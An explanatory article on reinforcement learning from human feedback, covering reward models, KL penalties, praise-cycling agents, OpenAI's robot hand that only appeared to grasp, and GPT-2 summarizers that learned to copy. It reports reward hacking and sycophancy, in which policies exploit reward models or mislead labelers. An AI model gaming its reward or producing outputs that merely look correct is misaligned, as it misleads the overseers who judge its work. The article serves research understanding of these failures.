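# Policies trained on human labels and the unintended behaviors the labelers rewarded

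## How human labels train a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on a reward based on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it for tasks such as writing a good summary or a helpful answer, where nobody can write a formula for success but a person can usually pick the better of two attempts. Researchers first used it on simulated agents, then on language models from around 2019, and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. RLHF is now one of several training stages. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert describes a common sequence in which developers fine-tune a model on example answers, apply RLHF to shape its style and its fit with people's preferences, and then train it further on problems whose answers a program can check.

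A model trained on human labels learns whatever behaviors raised its reward. If labelers tend to choose answers that are long, sound confident, or agree with the user, training makes those answers more common, whether or not anyone asked for them.

The model being trained is the *policy*, a rule that gives each possible output a probability. A *labeler* is a person whose judgments train the policy. An *evaluator* judges the policy's outputs in a test, and those judgments are not used in training.

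### From comparisons to a reward

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI described a training method that later work largely kept. They started with a language model, ρ, that could already continue a text plausibly. Given an input x, such as a news article, ρ assigns each possible output y a probability ρ(y|x). The policy, π, starts as a copy of ρ.

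The researchers sampled four outputs for each input and had labelers pick the best. They asked for choices rather than scores because people in early trials could not score quality consistently on a fine-grained scale. Choices are noisy too. When the researchers judged four-way comparisons themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. A choice also records only that the labeler preferred one output to the others on offer. As Lambert points out, labelers may pick an incorrect output or reject correct ones.

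Human judgments are too scarce to serve as the reward directly. Ziegler and colleagues ran each policy through two million outputs but collected at most 60,000 labels for any one of them. A second model, the *reward model*, fills the gap. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that returns a single number, r(x, y), and developers fit it so that its scores predict the labelers' choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that output y₁ beats output y₀ depends only on the gap between their scores:

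P(y₁ beats y₀) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A gap of zero means an even contest, a gap of one unit means that y₁ wins 73% of the time, and a gap of two units means 88%. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used pairs of summaries and trained the reward model to minimize the average of this loss:

loss = −log σ( r(x, winner) − r(x, loser) )

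If the model scores both outputs equally, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.31 when the winner scores one unit higher and rises to 1.31 when the winner scores one unit lower. The formula doesn't include the reason for a choice, so any feature that tends to accompany winning can earn a higher score, including features that aren't in the labelers' instructions.

Collecting more labels reduces the effect of independent errors that average to zero, but a systematic shift in raters' choices still passes into the fitted reward. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this distinction in its analysis of how temporary changes in raters' condition could distort their choices. Nobody has yet measured how large that distortion is in working systems.

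### From the reward to the policy

With the reward model in hand, developers train the policy by trial and error. The policy produces an output, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score is not the whole reward, though. From it developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

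R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ]

If the policy has made an output much more probable than it was under ρ, the logarithm is large and the output loses reward. Averaged over the policy's own outputs, the logarithm equals the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between π and ρ, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The term is therefore called the *KL penalty*, and the coefficient β sets its strength. Stiennon and colleagues include it to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep the policy near the sort of text the reward model was trained on. According to Lambert, most implementations still had such a penalty in 2026.

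For a fixed reward model, the policy that maximizes the average of R has an exact form:

π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. If we solve this equation for r and substitute the result into R, the average reward of any policy π becomes β log Z(x) − β KL(π, π*). The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the maximum is at π = π*.

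The best policy is the starting model with each output's probability reweighted by the exponential of its score divided by β. Modest differences in score can therefore become very large differences in behavior.

### An invented example: a taste for copying

Suppose a model summarizes articles, and 10% of its summaries just copy sentences from the source. Labelers prefer the copies in 73% of comparisons against other summaries, perhaps because they can quickly confirm that a copied sentence is accurate. The reward model therefore gives copies one extra unit of reward. Suppose also that no other difference between summaries affects the score. These figures are made up for illustration.

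At the optimum, the odds of copying equal the starting odds, 1 to 9, multiplied by exp(1/β):

| β | Multiplier on the odds | Share of summaries that copy |
|---|---|---|
| starting model | 1 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | about 45% |
| 0.25 | 55 | about 86% |
| 0.1 | about 22,000 | over 99.9% |

More than a quarter of the labelers' choices went against copying, yet at β = 0.1 the policy copies almost every time. The penalty is too small to prevent this. Moving from 10% copying to 100% produces a KL divergence of log 10, or about 2.3 nats. At β = 0.1, that lowers the reward by about 0.23, while the average score rises by 0.9.

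Even a slight preference among labelers can change the policy a lot. If copies won only 55% of comparisons, the gap in reward would be 0.2 units, which would still raise copying from 10% to about 45% at β = 0.1, and to about 99% at β = 0.03. Rare behaviors can also become common. A behavior found in one in a thousand of the starting model's outputs, with a full unit of extra reward, would reach 96% at β = 0.1. Only a behavior that the starting model never produces is certain to stay at zero.

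These values of β are realistic, though β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward to have a variance of 1 over the starting model's outputs, then used β = 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. After this rescaling, one unit of reward no longer corresponds exactly to a 73% win rate, but the order of magnitude is right. Their summarizers did learn to copy most of their text from the source.

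The example assumes that every copy earns the same bonus, and this simplification matters. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work through the general case in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, where the behavior is agreeing with a user's false belief rather than copying. (Their β is the reciprocal of the one here.) Under light optimization, a behavior spreads if the outputs that show it score higher on average than those that do not. Under heavy optimization, the highest-scoring outputs matter most, so a few exceptionally high scores can reverse the direction of the change. A behavior that labelers prefer in most comparisons may still not spread, because a few large losses can outweigh many narrow wins.

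They also tested the prediction on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. They then generated several new replies per question and kept the one with the highest score, a simple substitute for training known as best-of-N sampling. As the number of replies grew, agreement became more common on the questions where it had scored higher and less common on the others. This is good evidence for the amplification step but weaker evidence about labelers, because the scores came from reward models and not from people.

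Real training also stops short of the optimal policy. Ziegler and colleagues checked this in a side experiment where they knew the true reward function and could estimate the optimal policy. After two million outputs, the length of their main runs, there was still a significant gap between the trained policy and the optimal one, though more training largely closed it. The percentages in the table are best read as describing the policy that training moves toward, and a policy whose training ends early may show much less of the behavior.

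### How live the human signal is

The formulas treat the reward model r as fixed. In practice, r is reliable only for outputs similar to those the labelers compared, and the policy's outputs become less similar to them as it trains. Studies differ widely in whether labelers compare new outputs during training.

With *live labels*, people judge the current policy's outputs while training runs. In the live runs of Ziegler and colleagues, the software paused training whenever labels fell behind schedule, and it refitted the reward model 19 times after the initial fit. This system was hard to build and debug. It also weakened quality control, since a careless labeler's answers could reach the reward model before anyone noticed them. The policy still trained on the reward model's scores, not directly on people's labels.

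With *batched labels*, people judge a large set of outputs, developers retrain the policy, and the new policy produces the outputs for the next round. Ziegler and colleagues eventually recommended this arrangement, and it became common. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives a roughly weekly schedule for Anthropic's early assistant and Meta's Llama 2. Lambert describes contracts in which a labeling company delivers weekly batches over about six weeks. The terminology is confusing. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) calls collecting labels on successive snapshots of the policy "iterated online RLHF", while Stiennon and colleagues call their rounds "offline".

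A *fixed dataset* is further removed from the policy because it contains judgments that people made earlier, often about other models' outputs. The labelers don't see how the policy changes during training. For *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained one of their reward models on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two models.

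The last method, the *automatic stand-in*, replaces the human judgment itself. For programming tasks, Wen and colleagues lacked enough human evaluations to fit a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed two simple tests, chosen to resemble the checks that people write for themselves. Another AI model can also do the labeling, which is appealing because it is cheaper. Lambert puts one human comparison at a dollar or more and an AI judgment at under a cent. The mix of human and AI judgments behind the latest commercial models is unknown, so outsiders often cannot tell where on this scale a product belongs.

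In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64 choices. With fewer than 20,000 choices, their best method matched the results of training on a fixed set of 200,000 choices about the starting model's outputs. But a large reward model, itself trained on real human feedback, simulated all of these choices and also judged the results. The experiment therefore provides evidence about the timing of labels, but it cannot show whether people would have approved of what the policy learned.

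Live labels can correct a high score that a strange output gets by mistake, because a labeler who sees the output can vote it down, and the next refit lowers the score. But when the labelers like a behavior, every new round of judgments supports its high score, so live labels don't correct it.

### Telling human approval from reward-model error

Wen and colleagues separate three quantities that are easy to confuse. *Gold correctness* is whether an output is right by the best available standard, such as the judgment of experts with no time limit. The *human verdict* is what a person decides under ordinary conditions, with limited time and the usual shortcuts. The *training reward* is the score the policy trains on. In their programming task, a full suite of tests determined gold correctness, a student with ten minutes per program gave the human verdict, and two simple tests supplied the training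 reward.

Training directly optimizes only the training reward. If that reward rises while gold correctness stays flat, the failure has two possible causes. People may approve of the behavior, in which case the reward model has learned their preferences accurately. Or people may dislike it, and only the reward model scores it highly because it generalized badly from its training examples. Wen and colleagues regard exploiting the reward model alone as easier and less harmful. It is easier because the policy trains directly on that score, and less harmful because people who recognize a bad output can reject it.

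The policy's behavior is not enough to tell which fault is present. In the copying example, the policy would copy just as often whether the extra unit of reward reflected a real 73% win rate among labelers or an accident of the fit.

Researchers can distinguish behavior that people approve of from reward model errors by showing the final policy's outputs to new evaluators, whose judgments played no part in training. If the evaluators also favor the behavior, it has human approval. If they reject outputs that the reward model scores highly, the reward model is wrong. Stiennon and colleagues ran a similar check, though with their own labelers instead of new evaluators, and found that people came to disfavor the summaries when policies were optimized too far for the reward model's score.

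*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applied the same logic to AI judges. One AI model graded answers against a list of criteria during training, and a separate panel rechecked the criteria that the policy had newly learned to satisfy. On medical questions with a weak grader, the panel rejected about 39% of that new credit early in training and about 25 percentage points more by the end. No people took part, so the result concerns errors in the training reward and does not measure human approval.

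The choice of evaluators affects what the test can establish. They need to judge the final policy's outputs, because approval of the starting model's occasional copies is weak evidence about a policy that always copies. They also need roughly the same instructions and time as the labelers. Otherwise, they may reject something the labelers approved only because they are stricter or have different tastes. Ziegler and colleagues call going back to the same labelers "perilous". Doing so can show that the policy fits those people's judgments, but not that the judgments match what the researchers wanted. New evaluators may also share the labelers' blind spots, so researchers still need to compare their approval with gold correctness.

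## Simulated agents and robots trained on live human judgments, up to 2017

Before researchers applied human feedback to language models, they used it to train agents, which are policies that act step by step in a game, a simulation or the physical world. In the early systems, people gave all their labels live, rewarding or punishing an agent as they watched it act.

One such agent, Cobot, joined conversations in a text-based online community called LambdaMOO. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues let any user reward or punish it. Between May and October 2000 it took 63,123 actions, such as proposing a topic or introducing two users, and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 people. Cobot learned to match the tastes of the users who showed clear preferences, even though its average reward fell over those months. Isbell and colleagues concluded that average reward was a poor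 measure of learning, because people got bored with things they had once liked and satisfied users stopped giving feedback.

### TAMER and its two keys

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER. The labeler has one key for reward and one for punishment. Each press updates a model that predicts how the labeler would react to a given action in a given situation, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted reward. The model isn't updated when the labeler presses neither key, since the labeler may only have stopped watching. In fast tasks, several actions go by before a person can react, so TAMER spreads the credit for each press over the actions of the previous fraction of a second.

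Nine people used Knox and Stone's TAMER framework to train agents to play Tetris. By the third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines on average, while the published learning methods that Knox and Stone listed for comparison cleared five or fewer. The strongest of those methods eventually cleared more than 500,000 lines, but it needed 3,000 games to do so.

A TAMER agent maximizes only its next reward, rather than the sum of its future rewards as an ordinary reinforcement learning agent does. Knox and Stone reasoned that the labeler has already considered an action's consequences before pressing a key.

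### Praise that leads in circles

Someone teaching a dog to walk to the house will praise each step in the right direction. An agent that maximizes total praise may do better by walking part of the way, doubling back and earning the same praise again. A *positive reward cycle* is a route that returns to its starting point and earns more reward than punishment on every lap.

Suppose a person trains an agent on this small grid, with made-up rewards:

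| A | B | C | door |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | flower bed | wall | wall |

The path runs from the start through A, B and C to the door. The person gives +1 for each step forward along the path and +10 for the step through the door, which ends the episode. Stepping into the flower bed or back along the path earns −1, and stepping out of the bed earns nothing.

Walking straight to the door earns 1 + 1 + 1 + 10 = 13. A lap from the start through A, B and the flower bed back to the start earns 1 + 1 − 1 + 0 = 1. The agent can always add another point by walking one more lap before going to the door, so an agent that maximizes total reward never goes in. A bigger prize at the door wouldn't change this, because the prize will still be there after the next lap.

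Most agents discount future rewards, multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Going to the door is then worth 1 + γ + γ² + 10γ³, and circling forever is worth (1 + γ − γ²) / (1 − γ⁴).

| γ | Go to the door | Circle forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10.0 | 3.2 |
| 0.98 | 12.4 | 13.1 |
| 0.99 | 12.7 | 25.6 |
| 1 | 13 | no limit |

TAMER corresponds to γ = 0. Its agent takes the +1 at the start, at A and at B, then the +10 at C, and arrives in four steps.

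Such cycles need more reward than punishment, and real feedback has this surplus. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone totaled the feedback of 46 people who had trained agents on Tetris or on Mountain Car, a task in which a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Forty-five gave more reward than punishment, and the other gave equal amounts. Some of the Tetris labelers gave more reward even though their agents cleared less than one line per game.

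Knox and Stone trained agents to maximize the predictions of 19 reward models fitted to people's feedback on Mountain Car. With a discount factor of γ = 1, all 19 models produced the worst possible performance, even though the agents collected more predicted reward than they did with γ = 0. The researchers watched the agents for five of the models, and all five were going in circles.

The original labelers had been watching short-sighted TAMER agents, and they might have responded differently to an agent that circled. In a second experiment, 42 people trained agents live, each at one of five discount factors (γ). Many people adapted, and at γ = 0.99 and above most gave more punishment than reward. Success still fell as γ rose, and 35 of the 42 final reward models contained at least one positive cycle. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) gives a fuller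 account.

Knox and Stone's remedy was to remove the end of the episode, so that reaching the goal no longer cut off praise. The agent instead returned to the start and kept earning. Agents with γ = 0.99 now did about as well as short-sighted ones. They had also learned something about the goal itself. When the researchers blocked the usual route, 9 of 19 successfully trained agents found another, while none of those with γ of 0 or 0.7 did. But these agents could recalculate the value of every square many times per step, which is impossible in a large environment. When Knox and Stone concentrated the updates on nearby squares, the median time to first reach the goal rose from 70 steps to 250. They suspected that the surplus of praise was drawing agents back to familiar squares.

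In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), most participants gave feedback that an agent could exploit in this way. The study had 39 people train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house and stay out of the garden. Feedback ranged from −1, a mild shock, to +1, a few treats. One six-step loop cut back through the garden to the starting corner, and 36 of the 39 gave its steps a positive total, with an average of +1.20. Seventeen tended to praise any step on the path, including steps away from the house, so a dog could have earned treats by pacing back and forth.

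In a second experiment, 37 people taught one dog that seemed to improve over several days and then, on the last day, walked the loop. Twenty-four still gave it a positive total. Ho and colleagues concluded that people mostly use praise to tell the learner that a step was right, and expect the learner to take it that way. A later article by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*, examines the same contrast between communication and reinforcement.

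The dogs followed a script, so this study shows that people's feedback would reward a cycle, and Knox and Stone's agents show that a policy can learn one. In both cases people approved of individual steps rather than of circling, but an agent could accumulate reward by repeating those steps. A reward model can predict all of a person's reactions correctly and still produce this failure if the agent treats them as rewards to accumulate.

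### Standards that rise with the agent

Treating feedback as a fixed reward also assumes that the same action always earns the same response. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this assumption with another virtual dog, which had to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. Participants watched the dog walk to the goal three times and rated every step from −50 to 50. On the first two walks, some participants saw a bad dog that cut across the forbidden squares, some saw an "alright" dog that took a detour, and some saw a good dog that took the best route. On the third walk, every dog took the detour.

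The first step of that third walk was identical for everyone, but participants gave it an average of +9.8 after bad behavior, −18.3 after alright behavior and −10.8 after good behavior. This shows that people will reward an action when it is progress and punish it when it isn't. It doesn't show that praise declines steadily with each improvement, because the last two averages didn't differ significantly. Ho and colleagues had already seen praise for correct steps shrink as their dog improved, which could have been due to tiredness. Here, all the participants had watched the same number of walks, so tiredness can't explain the result.

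MacGlashan and colleagues call this *policy-dependent feedback*, and they model it with a quantity known as the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the total future reward the agent can expect after taking action a in situation s, and V(s) is what it can expect from its usual behavior in that situation. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. The middle action has an advantage of +1 if the agent usually takes the worst one, but −1 once the agent has learned to take the best. The best action's advantage shrinks to zero as it becomes routine, much as people tend to praise a skill less and less once it is mastered.

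Their algorithm, COACH, uses each piece of feedback as an estimate of the advantage, so any praise makes the action more likely. TAMER uses feedback as an estimate of a fixed reward, which caused a failure in a test on a small wheeled robot. One of the researchers first taught the robot to stay still near a ball, with many rapid rewards, and then to drive forward near a cylinder. Shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still, but when the trainer gave it a single reward for this, it drove forward. The trainer's live feedback had introduced an error into the learned reward. The single reward was smaller than the model had predicted for staying still, so that prediction fell below the one for driving forward. COACH avoided this problem, but Shah, Halpern and colleagues later found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) that it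 too can behave sub-optimally, even when the feedback really is the advantage. They proved that a modified version converges.

### Comparing short clips

Judging an agent's behavior live by pressing keys is practical when a robot learns in two minutes, but no person can do it for the thousands of hours of play that some agents need. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind, reduced the share of the agent's experience that people had to judge to less than 1%.

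"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) describes a system that showed a labeler two video clips of an agent, each one to two seconds long. The labeler picked the better clip, called a tie or answered "can't tell". A reward model scored each moment, and the Bradley-Terry formula used each clip's total to predict which one the labeler would prefer. Labeling continued while the agent trained and the reward model was refitted, but the labels were most frequent at the start. In the robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons were of an untrained agent, and the labeling rate fell as training went on. The system usually fitted three reward models and asked the labeler to compare the pairs of clips for which their predictions differed most.

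Comparisons avoid some of the problems with praise. If a labeler's standards rise, the labeler judges both clips by the higher standard. A general excess of praise also doesn't affect the comparison, because adding the same amount to every moment of two equally long clips doesn't change the difference between them. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the rewards to average zero. They also hid the ends of episodes from the agent, because an ending could reveal how well it had done. Knox and Stone's remedy was similar, but their motive was different.

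On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each. In Qbert the agent never cleared the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Contractors, who supplied most of the labels, took three to five seconds per answer. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 labels cost about $36, compared with roughly $25 for the computing. Each result with human labels comes from a single training run, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

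Some of what the labelers added was useful. In the racing game Enduro, an agent exploring at random rarely passes another car, so it can learn little from the game's score. Labelers tended to reward any progress toward passing, and the agent trained on their judgments scored higher than one trained on the score itself with a similar algorithm. The researchers also taught a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons that they made in under an hour. People had asked for these behaviors and could see them in the clips.

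Christiano and colleagues tested whether the timing of labels mattered by collecting all of them at the start of training. The agents did poorly. In Pong, a table-tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward. An untrained player loses far more points than it wins, so the early clips probably showed many examples of losing and few of winning.

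In this test, a program derived synthetic labels from the game's true reward, so no person approved of the endless volleys and there was no human error for the policy to exploit. The policy instead exploited the reward model, which had not been trained on play like this.

### The hand in front of the camera

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the same work, describes a different failure. A policy being trained to make a robot grasp objects instead learned to place the robot's hand between the camera and the object, so that the robot only appeared to be grasping it.

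The post says the policy tricked its "evaluators", but these people were labelers, because their choices trained it. On a flat screen, a hand in front of an object can look like a hand holding it, and this is presumably easier to achieve than a firm grip. If labelers choose clips of the false grasp over others, training makes it more common, so the trick doesn't require a plan to deceive anyone.

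OpenAI says people approved of this behavior because they believed they were seeing a grasp. In the terms Wen and colleagues later used, the human verdict was favorable but gold correctness was not. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth, and reports that this dealt with the problem. It gives no number of labels, no failure rate before or after the change, and no test with new evaluators. The case is good evidence that such a failure can happen, but it doesn't show how often.

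More labels during training could have corrected the Pong volleys, but they could not have corrected the false grasp unless the labelers could see how far the hand was from the object.

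## 2019: summarization policies that learned to copy

Two years after the false grasp, OpenAI applied the same approach to language models. The labelers now had everything they needed on the screen, a text and several summaries of it, but they still rewarded copying from the text, which the researchers had not asked for.

Ziegler and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on four tasks. In two, the policy continued a passage from a book, either in a happy mood or with vivid physical description. In the other two, it summarized Reddit posts or news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, reading up to 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) and writing up to 75.

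On the style tasks, labelers preferred text from policies trained with 5,000 labels to the starting model's text in 88% of comparisons for mood and 86% for description. Policies trained only on judgments of the starting model's outputs did about as well as policies trained on live labels, with splits of 50 to 50 and 48 to 52. Summarization was harder, and the researchers used as many as 60,000 labels for a single policy.

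### The labelers' task

Scale AI, a data-labeling company, supplied the labelers. The researchers explained the task with a short set of instructions and about 100 comparisons they had labeled themselves.

According to the instructions for Reddit posts, a good summary is useful, makes sense on its own and "accurately states the important points of the text". The only fault they list is including "information that doesn't appear in the text". The news instructions add a second, including quotations that don't appear verbatim in the article. Neither set mentions copying, and a summary made entirely of sentences from the source can hardly have either fault.

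Labels came in on a schedule that put most of them early in training. If N₀ is the number of labels collected before training starts, N the total, and t the fraction of training completed, the policy could continue only once the researchers had

l(t) = N₀ + (N − N₀) · (1 − (1 − t)²)

labels. Halfway through, (1 − t)² is 0.25, so 75% of the remaining labels are in. At t = 0.9 the figure is 99%. The researchers spaced the 19 refits of the reward model evenly by number of labels, so about three-quarters of them fell in the first half. Each refit started afresh and used every label collected so far.

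Collecting most labels early makes sense if the reward model benefits most from them at the start. But it also means that the final policy, the one people would use, received the fewest new labels. In the last tenth of training, the policy produced 200,000 summaries, while the schedule called for only 1% of the labels that were still to be collected when training began.

### Whole sentences from the source

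The trained policies mostly copied. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a blog post by the same researchers, gives the share of sentences in each model's summaries that do not appear in the source. The copying figures below are 100% minus that share. The researchers judged accuracy themselves, on 30 texts from each dataset, and counted a summary as accurate if the source supported all its statements. The "supervised" model is GPT-2 after ordinary training on the datasets' own summaries, with no human labels.

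| Summaries by | Copied sentences, Reddit | Copied sentences, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| starting GPT-2 | 4% | 8% | 6/30 | 6/30 |
| policy trained on 60,000 labels | 71% | 98% | 26/30 | 29/30 |
| supervised model | 3% | 16% | 8/30 | 19/30 |
| supervised model, then 60,000 labels | 6% | 30% | 11/30 | 20/30 |
| people (the datasets' own summaries) | 1% | 3% | – | – |

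The Reddit figure of 71% probably understates the copying, because a sentence with one word changed counts as new. When summarizing a post about a favorite musician, the policy skipped the opening remark and copied the next few sentences almost exactly, dropping the word "complicated" from one.

To estimate how large a reward would produce this much copying, suppose every copied sentence earned the same bonus, whatever surrounded it. Under the formula for the optimal policy, a bonus of about 0.6 units of the rescaled reward would raise copying from 8% to 98% on news, where β was 0.1. On Reddit, where β was 0.03, a bonus of about 0.12 units would raise it from 4% to 71%. The real bonuses were probably larger, since training stopped short of the optimum, but the results are consistent with labelers having only a mild preference for copying.

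The policy copied selectively. On Reddit it began its summary with the post's first three words 28.3% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time for the 3,762 posts that opened with a word such as "hi", "hey" or "so". For news the rate was 77.6% overall and 1.4% for articles with a colon in the first three words, which usually marks a label or heading. Ziegler and colleagues call the policies "smart copiers". They also point out that the starting model almost never copied such preambles either, so training with the reward model may have taught the policy only to copy, while its choice of where to copy carried over from GPT-2.

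Starting from the supervised model led to far less copying, 6% of sentences on Reddit and 30% on news. The supervised model initially copied about as much as plain GPT-2 on Reddit and twice as much on news, so a shortage of copies to reinforce doesn't explain the difference. The two models may have distributed their copying differently across texts. The optimal policy reweights the possible summaries of each text separately. If plain GPT-2 gave copying a small chance on nearly every text, training could increase it everywhere. If the supervised model copied often on a few texts and almost never on the rest, training could increase it much less. Differences between training runs could also have contributed, and nobody tested either explanation.

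This less extractive policy had the best average score of the researchers' models on ROUGE, an automatic measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. But the policy's summaries were accurate for only 11 of 30 Reddit posts, and the labelers preferred the policy that copied.

### What the labelers preferred

To compare two models, Ziegler and colleagues had each summarize the same 1,024 texts and asked three labelers which summary of each text was better, with the majority deciding. They also included *lead-3*, which copies the first three sentences of the text, and the *reference summaries* written by people. For Reddit, the reference is the author's own summary of the post, and for news it is the bullet-point highlights that came with the article.

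| Comparison | Reddit | News |
|---|---|---|
| policy beats starting GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| policy beats supervised model | 97% | 80% |
| policy beats supervised model, then 60,000 labels | 80% | 74% |
| policy beats reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| policy beats lead-3 | 45% | 40% |
| lead-3 beats reference summaries | 97% | 89% |

Labelers preferred the policy's summaries to human-written references 96% of the time, which worried Ziegler and colleagues. In the blog post, they write that they disagreed with the labelers, because the references seemed to them accurate and better at capturing the overall message.

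The lead-3 results are the best evidence that the reward model rewarded copying because its labelers preferred it. Lead-3 is a fixed, untrained rule, so it could not have learned to exploit an error in the reward model, as the policy might have. Labelers preferred lead-3 to the references on both datasets, and also to the policy.

These evaluations used the same pool of labelers and the same instructions as training, so they were a suitable test of whether those labelers liked the behavior. The researchers disagreed with the labelers, which suggests that some new evaluators would have too.

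### Copying as the easy way to be accurate

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the copying, and the simpler one doesn't assume that anyone made a mistake. Labelers were told to penalize unsupported statements, and GPT-2 was good at copying but bad at paraphrasing. It copied some of the time from the start. Because those copies were accurate, labelers chose them, and training made copying more common.

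The accuracy counts fit this well. Samples of 30 are small, but chance is very unlikely to produce a gap as wide as 26 against 8. The supervised models tended to swap names or merge sentences into something false. A separate study, *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), also supports this. Experts rated many models' summaries of 100 news articles, including summaries from Ziegler and colleagues' untrained GPT-2. On a scale of 1 to 5 for factual consistency with the article, the untrained GPT-2 averaged 3.40, one of the lowest scores in the study, while Lead-3 averaged 4.98.

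The way the researchers collected labels strengthens the case. Most training comparisons showed four summaries by the same policy. As the policy copied more, more of these comparisons must have consisted entirely of copies, leaving a labeler who disliked copying nothing else to pick. The exceptions were comparisons for tracking progress, which showed two of the policy's summaries beside two by the starting model. These also went into the reward model's training data, but the alternative to an accurate copy was usually a summary by a model that got its facts right on 6 texts in 30. This training did not use the reference summaries, so labelers seldom if ever chose between a copy and a good paraphrase.

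A preference for accuracy can explain why the policy learned to copy, but it explains the final comparisons less well. If labelers were choosing the more accurate summary, the policy should have beaten inaccurate models most often, and broadly it did. It won 91% to 97% of the time against models that were accurate on 6 or 8 texts out of 30, and 74% to 80% of the time against the three that were accurate on between 11 and 20. The references, which the researchers considered accurate, should then have been the hardest to beat, but the policy beat them 96% and 84% of the time.

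Copying is also a weaker guarantee of truth than the explanation implies. One Reddit post discussed a voting machine whose count did not match the official tally. Its author gave a made-up example, starting with "E.g.", of a machine that shows 120 votes when officials reported 100. The policy copied the example without the "E.g.", so the invented case reads as a report of what happened. In their own summary, the author wrote instead that nobody yet knew what the problem was. A labeler who checked each sentence against the post would find nearly every word there and might well approve.

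### Copying as a shortcut for labelers

The other explanation is that labelers may have taken a shortcut. Spotting a copied sentence is much faster than checking whether a paraphrase is faithful, so labelers who want to finish quickly can follow a rule that OpenAI puts as "if the summary copies, then select it." That would explain why labelers preferred both the policy and lead-3 to summaries that the researchers thought were better.

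The researchers inferred this rule from the labelers' choices, without timings or interviews to confirm it. Their agreement figures support it a little. Two of the researchers labeled 100 four-way comparisons from each of two tasks, and the team measured how often different people picked the same output (chance would give 25%).

| Who agrees with whom | Happy mood | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
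| two labelers | 38% | 46% |
| a researcher and a labeler | 44% | 38% |
| two researchers | 62% | 61% |

On Reddit summaries, the labelers agreed with one another more than with the researchers, which would fit a standard that the labelers shared and the researchers did not. On mood, the labelers agreed more with the researchers than with one another. The margins of error were about 2 points for pairs of labelers and 5 for the other pairs, so these differences could be due to chance. The figures show that the labels were noisy and that the labelers differed from the researchers. They provide little evidence about copying, which is a bigger problem, because the outputs compared all came from the starting model, which copied only about 4% of its sentences on Reddit. No such measurement exists for news.

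A preference for copying also can't explain why labelers chose lead-3 over the policy. The policy copied 98% of its sentences on news, so labelers who looked only for copying should have split about evenly between the two. They chose lead-3 on 60% of the 1,024 articles, with a margin of error of about 3 points, so something else about the summaries mattered to them. Perhaps three consecutive sentences read better than sentences selected from across the article, or a news article's opening covers more of the story.

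### Weak reference summaries

Both explanations depend on the references being the better summaries, which is doubtful for news. In *SummEval*, Fabbri and colleagues asked three people who had written papers on summarization to rate lead-3 and the news references from 1 to 5 on four qualities.

| | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lead-3 | 4.16 | 4.98 | 4.94 | 4.14 |
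| reference summaries | 3.26 | 4.47 | 4.79 | 3.77 |

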